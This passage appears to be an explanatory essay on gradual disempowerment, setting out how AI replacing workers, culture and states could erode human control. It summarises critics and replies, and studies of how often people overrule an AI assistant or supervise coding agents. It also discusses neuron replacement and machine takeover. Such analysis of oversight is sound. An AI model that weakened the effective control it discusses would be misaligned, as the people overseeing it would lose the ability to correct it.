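People could also lose control even if no machine wants to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people to function. If AI replaces people as workers, artists, officials and soldiers, that reason disappears.

Wages make up about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. Most people have money because companies need their work, and that money gives companies a reason to produce what people want. Competition pushes companies to let AI choose suppliers and investments, and expectations add to the pressure. If students think AI will soon read medical scans, fewer will train as radiologists, and hospitals will have to rely on AI more. Kulveit and colleagues warn that GDP could grow rapidly while a growing share of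 economic activity has nothing to do with human needs.

Ideas have always needed people to spread them, which limited how harmful they could be. A movement that ruined its followers eventually ran out of them. AI systems could keep such a movement's ideas going without healthy human followers. An early, mostly harmless example of something like this is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text became training data. Later models from other companies could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

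States need citizens to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army. Governments that rely on oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens, and a government that relied on taxes from AI companies might be too. Rulers also know that soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, so a government with automated police would have less to fear from protest.

A remedy in one area can create a weakness in another. For example, if the state taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but their income now comes from a government that no longer depends on them.

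The critic in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* disputes each part of the argument.

| System | Why it needs people now | What could replace them | The critic's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | They work and spend | AI workers | People own the capital, so they receive the income |
| Culture | They create and spread ideas | AI authors and companions | People with money still choose what to read and watch |
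| State | They pay taxes and staff the government | Taxes on AI, automated offices and police | Leaders keep their power and can ask honest AI for advice |

The critic thinks that if AI does what its users want, power is much more likely to end up with a few people than to be lost by everyone. The presidents of the United States and China and the heads of a few AI companies could ask an honest AI whether they were about to lose control, and they are few enough to agree on how to prevent it. The critic guesses that humanity losing power in this way is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from badly aligned AI.

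This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it offers little comfort to most people. If a few dozen people ruled with obedient machines, humans would still be the dominant intelligence, yet nearly all of them would have as little say as if the machines were in charge.

The critic also argues that handing decisions to AI could be wise, because a trustworthy AI might govern better than people do. People might then get more of what they want while making fewer decisions. They would still be in charge by the test of goals, as long as they could tell when the AI stopped serving them and could take the decisions back.

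*Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a reply to critics, argues that they answer worries about one part of society by relying on another. They expect the state to regulate the economy and culture to restrain the state, and each answer sounds reasonable alone. But if people become less necessary in all three at once, none of them can be counted on to correct the others.

*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* doubts that present institutions serve people as well as the argument assumes. If they do not, people have less influence to lose, but they are also less able to resist losing more.

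Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out organised resistance. People who lose their jobs to AI might strike, or elect a government that restricts it. Jedlička thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause major upheaval, a "social singularity", before the AI arrives. He is probably right that people would not give up control quietly. But their resistance would be most effective early, while companies still need workers and governments still need soldiers.

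### Formal and effective control

A person has formal control of a decision if the rules let them make it, and effective control if what they want changes the outcome. Britain's king has to approve every new law, but no monarch has refused since 1708. Beren points out that shareholders own a company while its managers largely run it, and expects this gap between ownership and control to widen when the managers are AI systems that investors cannot understand. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who still vote on laws but rely on AI to draft, explain and implement them.

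One sign of whether people effectively control an AI is how often they overrule it when it is wrong. In experiments reported in 2026, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant that they had secretly instructed to give some wrong answers. People who consulted it followed its wrong answers about four times in five. Paying them for correct answers and giving immediate feedback roughly doubled how often they overruled the wrong answers. These were short puzzles with little at stake, and a judge or surgeon might take more care.

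Evidence from people's ordinary work is less clear. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent approved 93% of its requests for permission. They may have stopped reading the requests, or most requests may have been sensible. Another Anthropic study that year found that new users let the agent work without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving every action to watching the agent and intervening, which keeps them in control if they notice the actions that matter.

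How often people overrule an AI is therefore not enough to go on. Suppose an AI gives bad advice 5 times in 100 and its supervisor overrules it 5 times in 100. If the supervisor picks out exactly the bad advice, control is complete. If the supervisor chooses at random, the expected number of mistakes caught is

5 × 0.05 = 0.25,

or one in every 400 pieces of advice. Employers could tell these cases apart by planting deliberate errors, as airport security services do when they send fake weapons through scanners. They would also have to check that people can act on what they notice. A minister who can see that an AI's budget is wrong has little effective control if nobody in the ministry can still draw up another one.

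### If people replace their neurons

Asking whether humans or machines would be in charge assumes that anyone can tell who is human. In a 2010 paper on the singularity, the philosopher David Chalmers considered four possible outcomes for people in a world with superintelligence: extinction, isolation, inferiority or integration. He preferred integration, and thought that people who wanted to match machines' speed would probably have to give up their biological brains entirely. One way would be to send tiny devices into the brain. Each device would learn to imitate a neuron, replace it and move on to the next, until no neurons were left.

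Chalmers first asks whether such a person would still be conscious. If every replacement works exactly like the original, the person behaves as before and says nothing has changed. Their consciousness could vanish suddenly, fade gradually or stay. Sudden loss seems unlikely to him because replacing a single neuron would have to cause it. Fading also seems unlikely to him because the person could, for example, lose their colour vision and sincerely insist that they still had it. He concludes that consciousness would most probably stay.

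The argument is persuasive but not conclusive. It holds only if artificial parts can do everything relevant that neurons do. People can also be badly wrong about their own experience. Some blind patients with damage to the visual part of the brain insist that they can see, although their behaviour shows that they can't.

Chalmers then asks whether the result would be the same person. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with artificial parts every month. After one month he is surely still Dave, and no later month seems different, so he should still be Dave after 100 months, when his brain is fully artificial. But suppose instead that a scanner copies Dave's brain into a computer without harming him. The original, whom Chalmers calls BioDave, seems to be Dave, so the copy, DigiDave, would be someone else. It is hard to see how destroying BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave.

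The two cases are hard to separate because surgeons could speed up the gradual replacement from years to hours and then to seconds, until it was almost the same as destroying Dave and starting a copy. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual replacement but unsure about instant replacement. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive a teleporter that rebuilt them from new matter, and 31% thought the person would die.

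Knowing whether Dave and DigiDave are the same person as the original Dave would not settle whether they are human. After 100 months Dave may be the same person, with the same wife and debts, but his brain no longer has any human cells. DigiDave may be a new person, but he remembers a human childhood and loves Dave's children. Whether either of them is human depends on whether the word refers to biology, ancestry or character.

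### One future, two descriptions

A forecast can sound good or bad for humans depending on whether the word "human" includes robots. Hanson once wrote that "the tiny fraction of future humans who are not robots" might live well, while most of our recognisable descendants would live near subsistence. A blogger on the economics site Econlib agreed with the forecast but did not count robots as human. He wrote that humans would live well above subsistence, while intelligent machines would vastly outnumber them and earn only enough to keep going.

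The same thing can happen with dominance. Suppose that by 2150 ten billion people have replaced all their neurons and run every government and large company, while one billion people have kept their original brains. Kurzweil could say that humans were still dominant, since he counts a merged civilisation as human. Someone who thinks a human needs a human brain would say that machines had taken over. Brooks, who expects no purely human "us" to remain, might say that there was no such group left to take over from, but in this world a billion unmodified people remain. The Edge essay calls "us versus the machines" the wrong mental model, because people are becoming the neurons of one immense brain. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because no single neuron decides what a brain does, and individual people might have as little control.

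Some differences remain whatever anyone calls the people in charge, and they also matter to whether such a change would be good.

| Question | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| How did it happen? | People chose it one by one | Employers or rulers forced them |
| What about those who refused? | They vote and own property | They live on what others allow them |
| How many have power? | Billions | A few owners, or a single system |
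| Do those in charge have feelings? | Yes | No |
| Can anyone reverse it? | Yes, by a vote | No |

Any combination of these answers could fit the 2150 example, and a person could describe each resulting world as ruled by humans or by machines. For the billion who kept their own brains, the second row might matter most. Hanson's retirees need the powerful to respect their property, whether the powerful began as software or were born human.
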